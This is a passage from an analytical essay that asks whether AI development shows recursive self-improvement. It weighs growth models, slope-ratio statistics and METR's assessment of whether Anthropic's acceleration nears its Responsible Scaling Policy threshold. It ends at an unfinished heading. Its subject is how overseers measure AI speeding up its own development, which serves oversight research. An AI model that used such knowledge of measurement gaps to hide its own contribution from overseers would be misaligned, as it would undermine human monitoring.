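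The equation builds on the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discusses a version in which *A* is the AI's computational efficiency. In this version *φ* is 1, because doubling the efficiency of AI researchers doubles how many of them the same chips can run.

If *θ* is constant, taking logarithms and differentiating gives:

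d ln *g*/d*t* = *λn* + (*φλ* − *β*)*g*

Here *n* is the growth rate of *L*. The left side is the rate at which growth speeds up, which for an index is its acceleration divided by its speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) derives an equivalent relation that counts AI's contribution as part of research effort.

A capability series provides at most *g* and d ln *g*/d*t*, but not *λ*, *n*, *φ* or *β*. To see the consequences, we can set *g* = 1, *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.7 and vary the feedback and the inputs.

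| Trend | Feedback, *φλ* | Growth of inputs, *n* | d ln *g*/d*t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, with feedback | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Steady, without feedback | 0 | 1.4 | 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 |
| Accelerating, with feedback | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Accelerating, without feedback | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 |

Growth rates of 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0 mean that inputs multiply by 2.7, 4.1 and 7.4 a year. The two steady trends look the same on a chart, so a steady trend doesn't rule out feedback. The two accelerating trends also look the same at first. On an index that rises by 15 points a year, each would accelerate by 4.5 points/year².

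The accelerating trends do separate later, if inputs keep growing at the same rates.

| Years later | Speed with feedback (points a year) | Speed without feedback (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 19.6 | 18.5 |
| 2 | 24.2 | 20.3 |
| 3 | 28.1 | 21.0 |

After one year, the speeds differ by about 1 point a year, but with eight models released over that year, the standard error of the latest speed would be 5.9 points a year. After three years the difference is large, but the growth of inputs and the strength of feedback would probably have changed by then.

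Even an analyst who knew the inputs exactly could not tell from the acceleration alone whether there was feedback. If *λ* is 0.5 and *n* is 1.0, an acceleration of 0.3 implies that *φλ* − *β* is −0.2. Feedback (*φλ*) of 0.5 with a *β* of 0.7 would produce this, and so would no feedback with a *β* of 0.2. In the second case, growth accelerates because improvements are getting harder more slowly than they used to, perhaps because someone has found a new approach with many easy improvements left.

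### Other reasons for a trend to speed up

Faster growth in spending is the simplest explanation for acceleration other than feedback. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. A company that spends a third of its research budget on staff and the rest on computing would increase its research inputs about threefold a year if its staff grew 2.5-fold and its computing 3.3-fold. If staff or computing began to grow faster, progress would accelerate even without any help from AI.

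Training compute is a poor guide to these inputs. By one of the same estimates, only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its models, and the rest went into experiments. A company could therefore run many more experiments, and learn faster, without any unusual growth in its training runs. Ruling out computing power as the cause requires checking both the computing power used for final training and the computing power used for experiments.

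Better AI also brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their model and note that it is already operating at AI companies. The loop can accelerate progress even if AI does no research.

A new technique can make all research more productive by raising *θ*, or it can raise capability just once. The best-known candidate is reasoning models, which Epoch AI linked to the 2024 speed-up.

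Developers can also get higher scores from an unchanged model by letting it use more computation on each question. Suppose every tenfold increase in computation per answer adds 3 index points. If companies held computation per answer constant for years and then began to raise it tenfold a year, the index would go from rising 14 points a year to rising 17, even if the models improved no faster than before. An analyst could detect this by testing old and new models with the same computation per answer.

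Scores also accelerate more than usefulness does if companies put more effort into training on tasks like those in the tests. But this objection is weaker against claims of a feedback loop than against claims about AI in general. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones, and an index full of coding tasks would still measure the skills a feedback loop needs. Todd therefore recommends watching Anthropic's own index, which probably contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch AI's.

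A single company may speed up because it started behind. If the frontier rises by 15 points a year and a company 10 points behind catches up in a year, its models gain 25 points, about 1.7 times the frontier's slope. The frontier hasn't accelerated, and the company will probably slow down once it can no longer copy what others have shown to work. Looking at several companies and reporting the one that sped up also raises the chance of a false alarm. With five companies on steady trends and a 5% false alarm rate for each, there is a 23% chance that at least one appears to accelerate, if the errors are independent.

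Todd compared several of these explanations soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which looked like six months of progress in two months on the AECI. The jump might have been a fluke, or a sign that Anthropic was catching up. It might have come from an unusually large training run, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. AI might have learned general skills for long tasks. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to make progress three times as fast.

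Todd tested the last explanation with arithmetic. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Research also needs computing power, so this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's researchers put their own productivity gain at fourfold, but the company estimated that even this would less than double the pace of progress. If the relation between Greenblatt's 1.6-fold and 1.2-fold figures holds for larger gains, tripling the pace would require researchers to be about 17 times as productive.

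Todd therefore thought a fluke, catching up or a large training run was a more plausible explanation than recursive self-improvement. A fluke has since become less plausible, because the unreleased models that thezvi discusses were also above the old trend.

### When feedback can sustain itself

A feedback loop can speed up research and still depend on growing budgets. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no further growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. In the equation above, this means setting *n* to zero. Growth then speeds up only if *φλ* is greater than *β*, which means AI's contribution increases faster than the problems get harder.

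The accelerating example with feedback fails this test, because its *φλ* is 0.5 and its *β* is 0.7. If its inputs stopped growing, progress would begin to slow. Progress can therefore accelerate, with a real feedback loop contributing to it, and still not be the runaway process that people often mean by recursive self-improvement.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, an acceleration sustains itself if the product of three elasticities exceeds 1. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. The model separates capability from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less training compute to reach the same capability.

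One number is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They set this to 1 because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. Another is how much capability rises with efficiency. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, and estimate that capability rises about 6.5 ECI points for every 2.7-fold increase in efficiency, or 15 points for a tenfold one. The remaining number, how much research effort increases with each ECI point, is the least well known. The threshold is where the product of the three numbers reaches 1, which takes about 15% more research effort per point (1 × 6.5 × 0.15 ≈ 1).

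Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Opus 4.7, so to reach the threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. A rough estimate of the actual effect uses the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. If AI had no effect on productivity at the start and a fourfold effect at the end, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain was about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold effect.

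Nine per cent is well below 15%, so they conclude that the feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining. But this conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Their review includes an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, measured across the whole development process, improves tenfold a year. The next table gives the product of the three numbers for both rates of efficiency growth, assuming research effort triples each year.

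| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Fourfold effect on productivity | 1.6-fold effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Tenfold a year | 1.18 | 0.40 |

With tenfold growth and the fourfold effect, the product is already above 1. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, and it covers only engineering work, which is one part of research. But an average over 16 points doesn't show any recent increase, and they expect each new point to be worth more than the last. The calibration is more useful for identifying what companies should measure than for deciding whether they have crossed the threshold.

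Feedback well below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. If inputs grow at a constant rate, the equation above gives a steady speed that is 1/(1 − *φλ*/*β*) times the speed without feedback. The ratio *φλ*/*β* plays the same role as the product in the table, so a value of 0.56 would eventually multiply the speed by 2.3. AI could therefore double a company's pace of progress while that progress still depended on buying more chips every year.

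A self-sustaining acceleration may also be short. AI will probably help more with some parts of development than others, and some parts have little room for improvement. For example, if the code that controls the chips runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double it. Cunningham and colleagues expect such accelerations to end when the parts that AI can't improve hold back the rest.

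### Fast growth and amplification

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold from the theory of stability. He defines a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use to determine whether an infection spreads:

*R* = *χa*/*σ*

Here *a* is how much a gain in capability would increase later research productivity if the company used everything AI produced. A fraction *χ* of this gain survives review, testing and training and reaches the next model. *σ* is how quickly further improvements get harder. If *R* is above 1, a small gain in capability leads to larger gains in later development cycles, and if *R* is below 1, the effect fades.

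For example, *R* is 0.75 when *a* = 3, *χ* = 0.5 and *σ* = 2. If the company gets better at checking and adopting the AI's work, so that *χ* rises to 0.8, *R* becomes 1.2 without any change in the AI's ability. The threshold therefore doesn't correspond to any particular score on a capability index.

Hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up development, but in Burtsev's basic model it increases the feedback and the effect of rising difficulty in the same proportion, leaving *R* unchanged. A company with enough money can therefore progress very quickly while *R* stays below 1. *R* can also rise above 1 without visible acceleration. Suppose improvements take half a year to affect later research, and difficulty alone would shrink a small lead at a rate of 1 per year. The lead would then take about 11 years to double if *R* is 1.1, and about 16 months if *R* is 2.

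Burtsev concludes that rapid growth is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" that AI development has crossed the threshold. Growth therefore can't prove the crossing, but it can still make it more probable. A fever is neither necessary nor sufficient for influenza, yet a doctor who finds one should think influenza more likely. Likewise, acceleration with a likelihood ratio of 2.7 is some evidence of recursive self-improvement. We can't get a better ratio from Burtsev's model, because nobody has measured *a*, *χ* or *σ*, and he chose the values in his simulations to illustrate different outcomes.

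His model also suggests that data from one company may be too narrow. Improvements spread between companies through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose two companies each have an *R* of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Their combined *R* is 1.1, so progress amplifies itself across the two companies even though neither could sustain it alone.

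### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

People who see growth rates rising sometimes conclude that capability will become infinite on a particular date. Many models of self-improvement make this conclusion easy to reach, because in them the speed of progress is proportional to a power of capability, *A*^*r*. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential, and if *r* is even slightly above 1, capability becomes infinite in a finite time.

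Ord shows that this all-or-nothing result comes from the choice of formula. If the speed is proportional to *A* ln *A* instead, capability eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. His example is a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, it would roughly follow *e*^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months. On that curve, the measure would be over a thousand times its starting value after a year and would never reach a vertical asymptote.

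Such growth becomes much more likely once we account for the time that feedback takes. Before a successor can contribute, an AI system has to help design it, and the company has to train and test it. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, however large, so capability can't become infinite by that date.

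An infinite result in a finite time requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first generation took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, all of them would finish within four years. If the generations instead took two years divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, they would also shrink towards zero, but their total length would have no limit.

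Real cycles probably can't shrink indefinitely. Ord thinks a plausible path starts with exponential growth at human speed, speeds up as AI shortens the cycles, and then settles into much faster exponential growth before levelling off. During that faster exponential phase, AI could be doing all the research while capability plotted on a logarithmic scale showed no acceleration, so an analyst who looked only at that phase might conclude that no feedback existed.

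Ord also concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion in the strict mathematical sense, where capability becomes infinite. That depends on how the speed of progress responds to every future level of capability. If a 1% rise in capability increased the speed of progress by more than 1%, he would still count that as limited evidence for an explosion.

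### Evidence that can separate the causes

However, feedback becomes a much better explanation for an acceleration if inputs have grown no faster than before, because faster spending then can't explain it. We can calculate how much better by splitting the earlier probabilities of acceleration, 0.8 and 0.3, according to whether input growth stayed the same. Suppose the chance that it did is 60% under either hypothesis.

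| Growth of inputs | Probability of acceleration with a strong loop | Probability without one | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 64% |
| Faster than before | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 28% |

The averages are still 0.8 and 0.3. The same chart is therefore strong evidence of feedback in one case and almost no evidence in the other. Even with a ratio of 7, the acceleration could be due to a new technique, companies catching up, or errors in the index.

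The growth equation gives the same result in a different form. Suppose that before AI could help with research, capability grew steadily at *g* = 1, inputs grew at 1.4, and *λ* was 0.5. Then *β*, the rate at which improvements were getting harder, must have been 0.7. If inputs keep growing at 1.4, progress starts to accelerate at 0.3, and nothing else in the equation has changed, then *φλ* is 0.3.

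Measuring input-adjusted growth of this kind requires figures that companies rarely publish. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to report how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they split research spending between staff, experiments, data and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Public estimates of training compute are unreliable for models released since 2024, and there is almost no data on how much companies spend running AI for their own research.

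That last item is growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had increased 100-fold in six months. AI labour depends on both the number of chips and the ability of the AI running on them. If an analyst counts all AI labour as an input, adjusting for inputs removes the feedback the analyst is trying to detect. Counting only the chips avoids this.

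Algorithmic efficiency is also difficult to separate from scale. One estimate is that the efficiency of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, improves 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for frontier models. Some of the gains that analysts credit to better algorithms may therefore appear only because companies also built larger computers.

**Measured research uplift** is a more direct sign of feedback, but most figures so far come from surveys. In Anthropic's survey of 18 researchers, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a similar survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier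 METR research had found that people judge their own uplift poorly.

Surveys probably overestimate the uplift from AI, but experiments that observe people at work may underestimate it. In a February update on its studies of software developers, METR (2026) quotes a participant who avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, in case the study made them do those tasks without AI. If the tasks on which AI helps most are left out, the measured uplift is too low.

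A rise in code output doesn't establish recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa points out that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit. For an engineer who used to spend half the day coding, that limit is a doubling. An eightfold increase therefore means that either the other work also sped up or much of the extra code is worth less. Kwa's estimate of the uplift depends on assumptions about such bottlenecks, and he notes that others at METR disagree with it.

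Timing provides another check. If AI causes an acceleration, the acceleration should start about one development cycle after researchers begin to use AI heavily. The April 2024 speed-up in the ECI came too early, because Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, only in February 2025. Even then, as Cunningham and colleagues note, estimates of AI's effect on engineers' productivity were not clearly above zero. If the 2024 speed-up was real, something other than AI research assistance probably caused it. The speed-up is also a reason not to set the probability of acceleration without a self-improvement loop much below 0.3.

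An acceleration that follows heavy use of AI in research is consistent with recursive self-improvement, but cause and effect could run the other way. Researchers use AI more when it gets better, so a new technique that improved the models would raise both the scores and AI's share of the work. More specific predictions help distinguish the two explanations. If AI is speeding up its own development, the parts of research where it is most useful, such as making models cheaper to run, should accelerate before the design of new architectures, where ideas take longer to check. Companies that rely more on AI should also accelerate more than those with similar budgets that rely on it less.

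People can still read the same results differently. A January 2026 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, discussed in Jang's *Underdetermination at the frontier*, found that the dispute would be hard to settle in advance with evidence. When AI automates more research tasks, people who expect rapid progress see a feedback loop getting stronger, while sceptics say AI is automating the easy tasks and will soon run into the hard ones. Better access narrows the disagreement but doesn't remove it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of the company's acceleration to AI, but notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations".

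An experiment would avoid many of these problems. A company could randomly give some research teams more AI assistance, staff or computing power, and compare their progress with that of other teams. Random assignment would prevent the best teams, or those with the easiest problems, from choosing the most AI. Cunningham and colleagues propose such experiments with labour and computing power but acknowledge that they would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking research managers how much faster their research would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

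## The test at Anthropic: slope ratios and METR's assessment

Anthropic has to estimate its own acceleration because its Responsible Scaling Policy calls for stronger precautions once acceleration reaches a threshold. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to it, with automated research as a plausible cause. Rodriguez describes this more simply as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one.

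Comparing the latest pace with the fastest earlier pace, rather than the average, makes the threshold harder to reach. Suppose a company's index rises by 12 points one year, 18 the next and 30 the year after. The latest pace is twice the average of the first two years, but only about 1.7 times the pace of the second.

The test also depends on how much of the doubling AI has to explain. If the pace doubles and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace 1.8-fold. Under Rodriguez's wording, AI itself has to produce the doubling, so at the same 80% share the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one. This difference matters because Anthropic's estimates have been close to two since August 2026.

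### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic can check its pace by calculating a slope ratio from the AECI. Claude Mythos Preview made this check urgent in spring 2026. Todd interprets the model as six months of AECI progress in two months. At the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, that is about 4.5 points more than two months would normally bring. But a slope ratio calculated from one such model depends almost entirely on where the analyst places the bend in the trend line.

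| Bend placed before Mythos Preview | Extra speed (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 27 | 3.0 |
| 6 months | 9 | 1.7 |
| 12 months | 4.5 | 1.3 |

Anthropic concluded at the time that AI was not yet doubling its pace, even though its researchers thought they were four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored only about one point above the old trend, which made Mythos Preview look more like an exception.

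By August the company was much closer to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes that month's public risk report, in which Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible.

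Anthropic then published two system cards, the documents in which it describes its tests of a new model. According to thezvi, Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7-fold in the later card for Haiku 5.5.

| Estimate, 2026 | Speed-up | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on Mythos Preview, spring | Less than 2 | Overtaken by the August report |
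| Public risk report, August | Less than 2 | METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold |
| Private risk report, August | Just below 2, possibly more | METR derived 1.97 from one of its indicators |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 | Overtaken by the Haiku 5.5 card |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 | Overtaken when METR added unreleased models |
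| METR's assessment, 5 November | 1.9 | METR's own wider judgement is "about twice" |

The August estimates measure how much AI speeds up research, while METR's 1.9 measures how fast scores rise, whatever the reason. Together, the numbers therefore don't show that Anthropic slowed down between August and September and then sped up again.

### What METR was able to see

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures for the training compute used in each area, and benchmark results for internal models. They also saw the company's analyses of its own acceleration and its forecasts for future models. The forecasts matter because Anthropic's threshold covers expected as well as observed progress.

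*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models, so it depended on results that Anthropic supplied for the newest and most informative points on the chart.

Three of those points are models codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that their training finished in July, August–September and September–October respectively. METR also identified an older model, Unreleased 2022. Including the three recent models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so even a serious mistake in their scores or dates couldn't explain most of the speed-up, though it could easily change whether the ratio was closer to 1.5 or 2.

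METR had some independence from Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Faster progress might attract investors but also alarm regulators, so it is hard to say which result would have suited Anthropic.

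The finding also went against what the team had expected. METR reasoned that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends on growth in computing power, so some other input would probably have to grow remarkably fast to produce one. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year, according to thezvi. The team doesn't seem to have set out to confirm an acceleration, which matters because people who do can usually find a way of drawing the lines that shows one.

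### A slope ratio of 1.9

METR placed the change in slope in October 2025 and estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had since risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News quotes METR as equating the past year's benchmark progress with that of the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of forum comments that includes several redrawn versions of METR's chart, gives a slope of 29 points a year for the recent trend. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the earlier trend. Lowering that earlier slope by less than one point a year would be enough to bring the ratio to 2. The ratio would be 2.1 if the earlier slope were 13.6 points a year, the figure Anthropic once gave for its old trend. The two slopes may come from different editions of the index, so 2.1 isn't a better estimate,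 but 1.9 is clearly too close to the threshold for its second digit to mean much.

The interval gives the same impression. If we treat it as a posterior distribution for the logarithm of the ratio, with a flat prior, the ratio has about a 40% probability of exceeding 2 and a very close to 100% probability of exceeding 1.

Lorica reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies reduced the ratio to 1.4. The lowest ratio, 1.1, is well below the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 because the interval covers the error of one method, not the analyst's choice between methods. A reader who sees only the interval will think its lower half is better established than it is.

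People chose October 2025 as the breakpoint when they could already see scores on both sides of it, so an ordinary interval is too narrow, as it is for any searched breakpoint. On a log scale, the ratio of 1.9 is about four standard errors above 1, which would mean no change in slope. Searching over dates in a series as short as Epoch AI's raises the threshold for a 5% test to about 3.1 standard errors, or about 3.8 if neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.2. METR's series has different dates and errors, so these thresholds are only a rough guide. Choosing the date in hindsight probably doesn't explain the bend, but strongly correlated errors could still make it doubtful.

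The choice of date has more effect on the size of the ratio. If the old trend rose by 15.3 points a year and the latest model is 13.7 points above that trend's projection, a bend in October 2025 gives a ratio of 1.9. With the same two numbers, a bend in April 2025 gives 1.6, and a bend in January 2026 gives 2.2.

METR's overall judgement allows for more uncertainty than the interval does. Most of the staff who worked on the project think Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The team disagreed even about that. Because the estimates vary between methods, 1.3 to 3 is a better range to quote than the interval.

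METR also lists reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would inflate any ratio with that period in the denominator. If a normal rate would have been 20% higher, the ratio would be 1.6. The estimate could instead be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen further very recently, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work.

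### Sped up, or still speeding up

The ratio of 1.9 is an average over a year. Anthropic's pace might have jumped to 29 points a year in October 2025 and stayed there, in which case its acceleration is now zero. Or the pace might have risen in a straight line from the old rate, in which case it had to reach 2.8 times that rate, or about 43 points a year, by the end of the year to average 1.9 times.

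The scores could probably distinguish these two extremes, but not the cases in between. With eight models in a year, the standard error of the acceleration would again be about 11 points a year per year. That is small enough to detect a pace that rose from 15 to 43 points a year, but too large to distinguish a pace that jumped to 24 and then rose to 34 from a flat 29.

A naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, according to thezvi. That forecast requires the pace to keep rising, but a broken line with one slope before October 2025 and another afterwards shows only a single change of pace. METR is concerned about the next year for a different reason. It found no sign that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would block further progress in the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks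 changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### One jump at Mythos

The most obvious alternative to a change of pace is a single jump at Mythos. As thezvi concedes, the public models alone don't rule this out. We can estimate how much of the speed-up such a jump could explain.

The AECI rose at 29 points a year instead of 15, so it gained about 14 points more in the past year than it would have on the old trend. Mythos Preview was about 4.5 points above that trend. A single jump of that size accounts for a third of the extra gain and gives an average pace of about 20 points a year, or 1.3 times the old one. Anthropic would have needed three such jumps in a year to reach 29, and a change of pace is a simpler description of that pattern.

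A jump combined with a smaller change in slope is harder to dismiss. dprkay, a reader working from a published chart, finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well. This model has one more adjustable parameter than a bend alone, so some improvement in fit is automatic. dprkay also acknowledges that the result matches a prior belief in a large jump plus moderate acceleration. Even so, the difference between 1.63 and 1.9 matters in practice. If the smaller ratio is right, Anthropic is not near its threshold, and part of the apparent acceleration came from building a larger family of models.

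The chart also contains less information than its number of points suggests. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each share a date with a public model and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same pretrained model. If so, the errors within each pair are probably very similar, and counting them as separate observations makes the recent slope seem more certain than it is.

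### Reasoning models, a year late

In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment appeared, nostalgebraist raises a more serious objection, accepting that the pace changed but disputing the cause. nostalgebraist argues that splitting the 2024 speed-up in the ECI by company shows that it happened at OpenAI, whose models then led the index for a while. Anthropic's models show no similar speed-up that year. Their slope suddenly doubled in late 2025, with a roughly straight line on each side of the change, much as OpenAI's had in 2024.

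OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times, so the frontier has not sped up twice and is not rising four times as fast as in 2023. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI assistance, because coding agents were not good enough in 2024. Anthropic's speed-up is probably the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

Several facts fit this explanation. The ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, as we would expect if part of Anthropic's speed-up was catching up. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the bend occurred. The finding on training compute doesn't rule out this explanation, since a company can move computing power towards reinforcement learning, or use it better there, without its total growing any faster.

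The comparison also weakens an argument on the other side, Rodriguez's claim that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. That is true of a breakthrough that raises scores once, but not of one that opens a new way to keep improving. The ECI frontier sped up in 2024, almost certainly not because of AI assistance, and kept rising at about 14 points a year for two years. The faster progress at Anthropic has lasted only one year.

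The delay is hard to explain on nostalgebraist's account, which requires Anthropic to have missed, for about a year, most of a gain that its main competitor had already shown to be possible. That could have happened, but METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the present acceleration to AI. How much weight METR's judgment deserves depends on evidence that outsiders can't inspect.

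### From the speed-up to its cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, because it had the company's figures and the growth required would have been so large that it would be hard to overlook in them. Suppose training compute had been growing threefold a year and produced all of the gains on the index, in proportion to its logarithm. To raise the slope 1.9-fold, compute would have had to grow eightfold a year. If compute produced only half of the earlier gains and the other sources of gains continued at the same rate, it would have had to grow more than twentyfold a year.

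Anthropic did use more computing power than before, as it had every year. Only faster growth in training compute was ruled out as a cause. METR considered experiment compute as a possible bottleneck for future progress, but its statement of confidence doesn't cover experiment compute as a past cause.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, that is, of the increase in pace, not of all progress. With a ratio of 1.9, the increase is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. This subtraction assumes that the effects of the different causes add together. They may not, since better AI is probably more useful to a company that also has a good new training method.

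The estimate has no confidence interval and didn't come from a formula. It rests partly on elimination, with compute excluded as a cause and one-off causes judged unlikely to last. It also rests on METR's interviews with Anthropic staff and on the staff surveys, which METR reads as suggesting that AI use doubles the pace of capability progress. That is close to the measured ratio, but the agreement would be stronger evidence if the two were independent. Anthropic's researchers presumably know how their models have been scoring, and those who know that progress has doubled may well credit AI.

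The surveys are the weakest part of the evidence. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model in October said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

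If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the overall pace about doubles. If it makes the same 55% six times as fast, the overall pace is about 1.8 times the original. Employees could therefore report that their productivity had doubled since the summer, from a sixfold to a twelvefold gain, while the company moved only 9% faster. METR's estimate of the overall pace is compatible with a twelvefold gain, but also with almost any other large gain.

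Records of output avoid the problem of self-report but have other problems. Kwa (2026) infers from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. This conclusion is disputed, and it assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. A gain in output per researcher also doesn't necessarily produce an equal gain in the pace of progress. In Greenblatt's earlier figures, a 1.6-fold gain in productivity corresponds to a 1.2-fold gain in pace. If the same relation holds, a twofold gain in productivity would raise the pace only about 1.3-fold.

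Taken at face value, that would explain less than half of the measured speed-up, and most of the rest of METR's case is not public. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to thezvi, the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

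METR was able to show the AECI scores, including those of unreleased models, and within days a forum user had redrawn the chart and proposed a rival trend. The redactions prevent outsiders from reanalyzing the other main finding, the 80% figure, in the same way. Better access might not bring agreement, though, since researchers at METR and Anthropic, who saw the evidence, remain uncertain how to combine it.

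### Whether work has sped up as much as scores

METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks and is less certain about broader ones. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with AI use at Google and OpenAI is the strongest public reason for that caution. We can estimate how quickly the gap he found between test scores and real work would have to grow to cancel the speed-up at Anthropic.

The AECI gained about 14 points more in the past year than it would have on its old trend. If 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, as they roughly did for the ECI at its launch, this is 2.7 extra doublings. For progress on real work to have continued at its old pace, the gap between performance on tests and performance at work would have had to widen almost sevenfold in one year. Naam thinks this gap is widening, but a sevenfold change in one year would be a very large part of the 33-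 to 41-fold gap he measures in total.

His data also come from other companies, so they can't show that Anthropic's real pace stayed the same, but they are some evidence that the practical speed-up may be smaller than 1.9. A smaller practical speed-up matters less for the threshold than it might seem, because AI research includes many tasks with clear answers.

Staff told METR that research is speeding up mainly because AI assists people, not because it contributes fully autonomously, although there are signs that autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. The feedback METR describes is therefore recursive self-improvement only in the wider sense.

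### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

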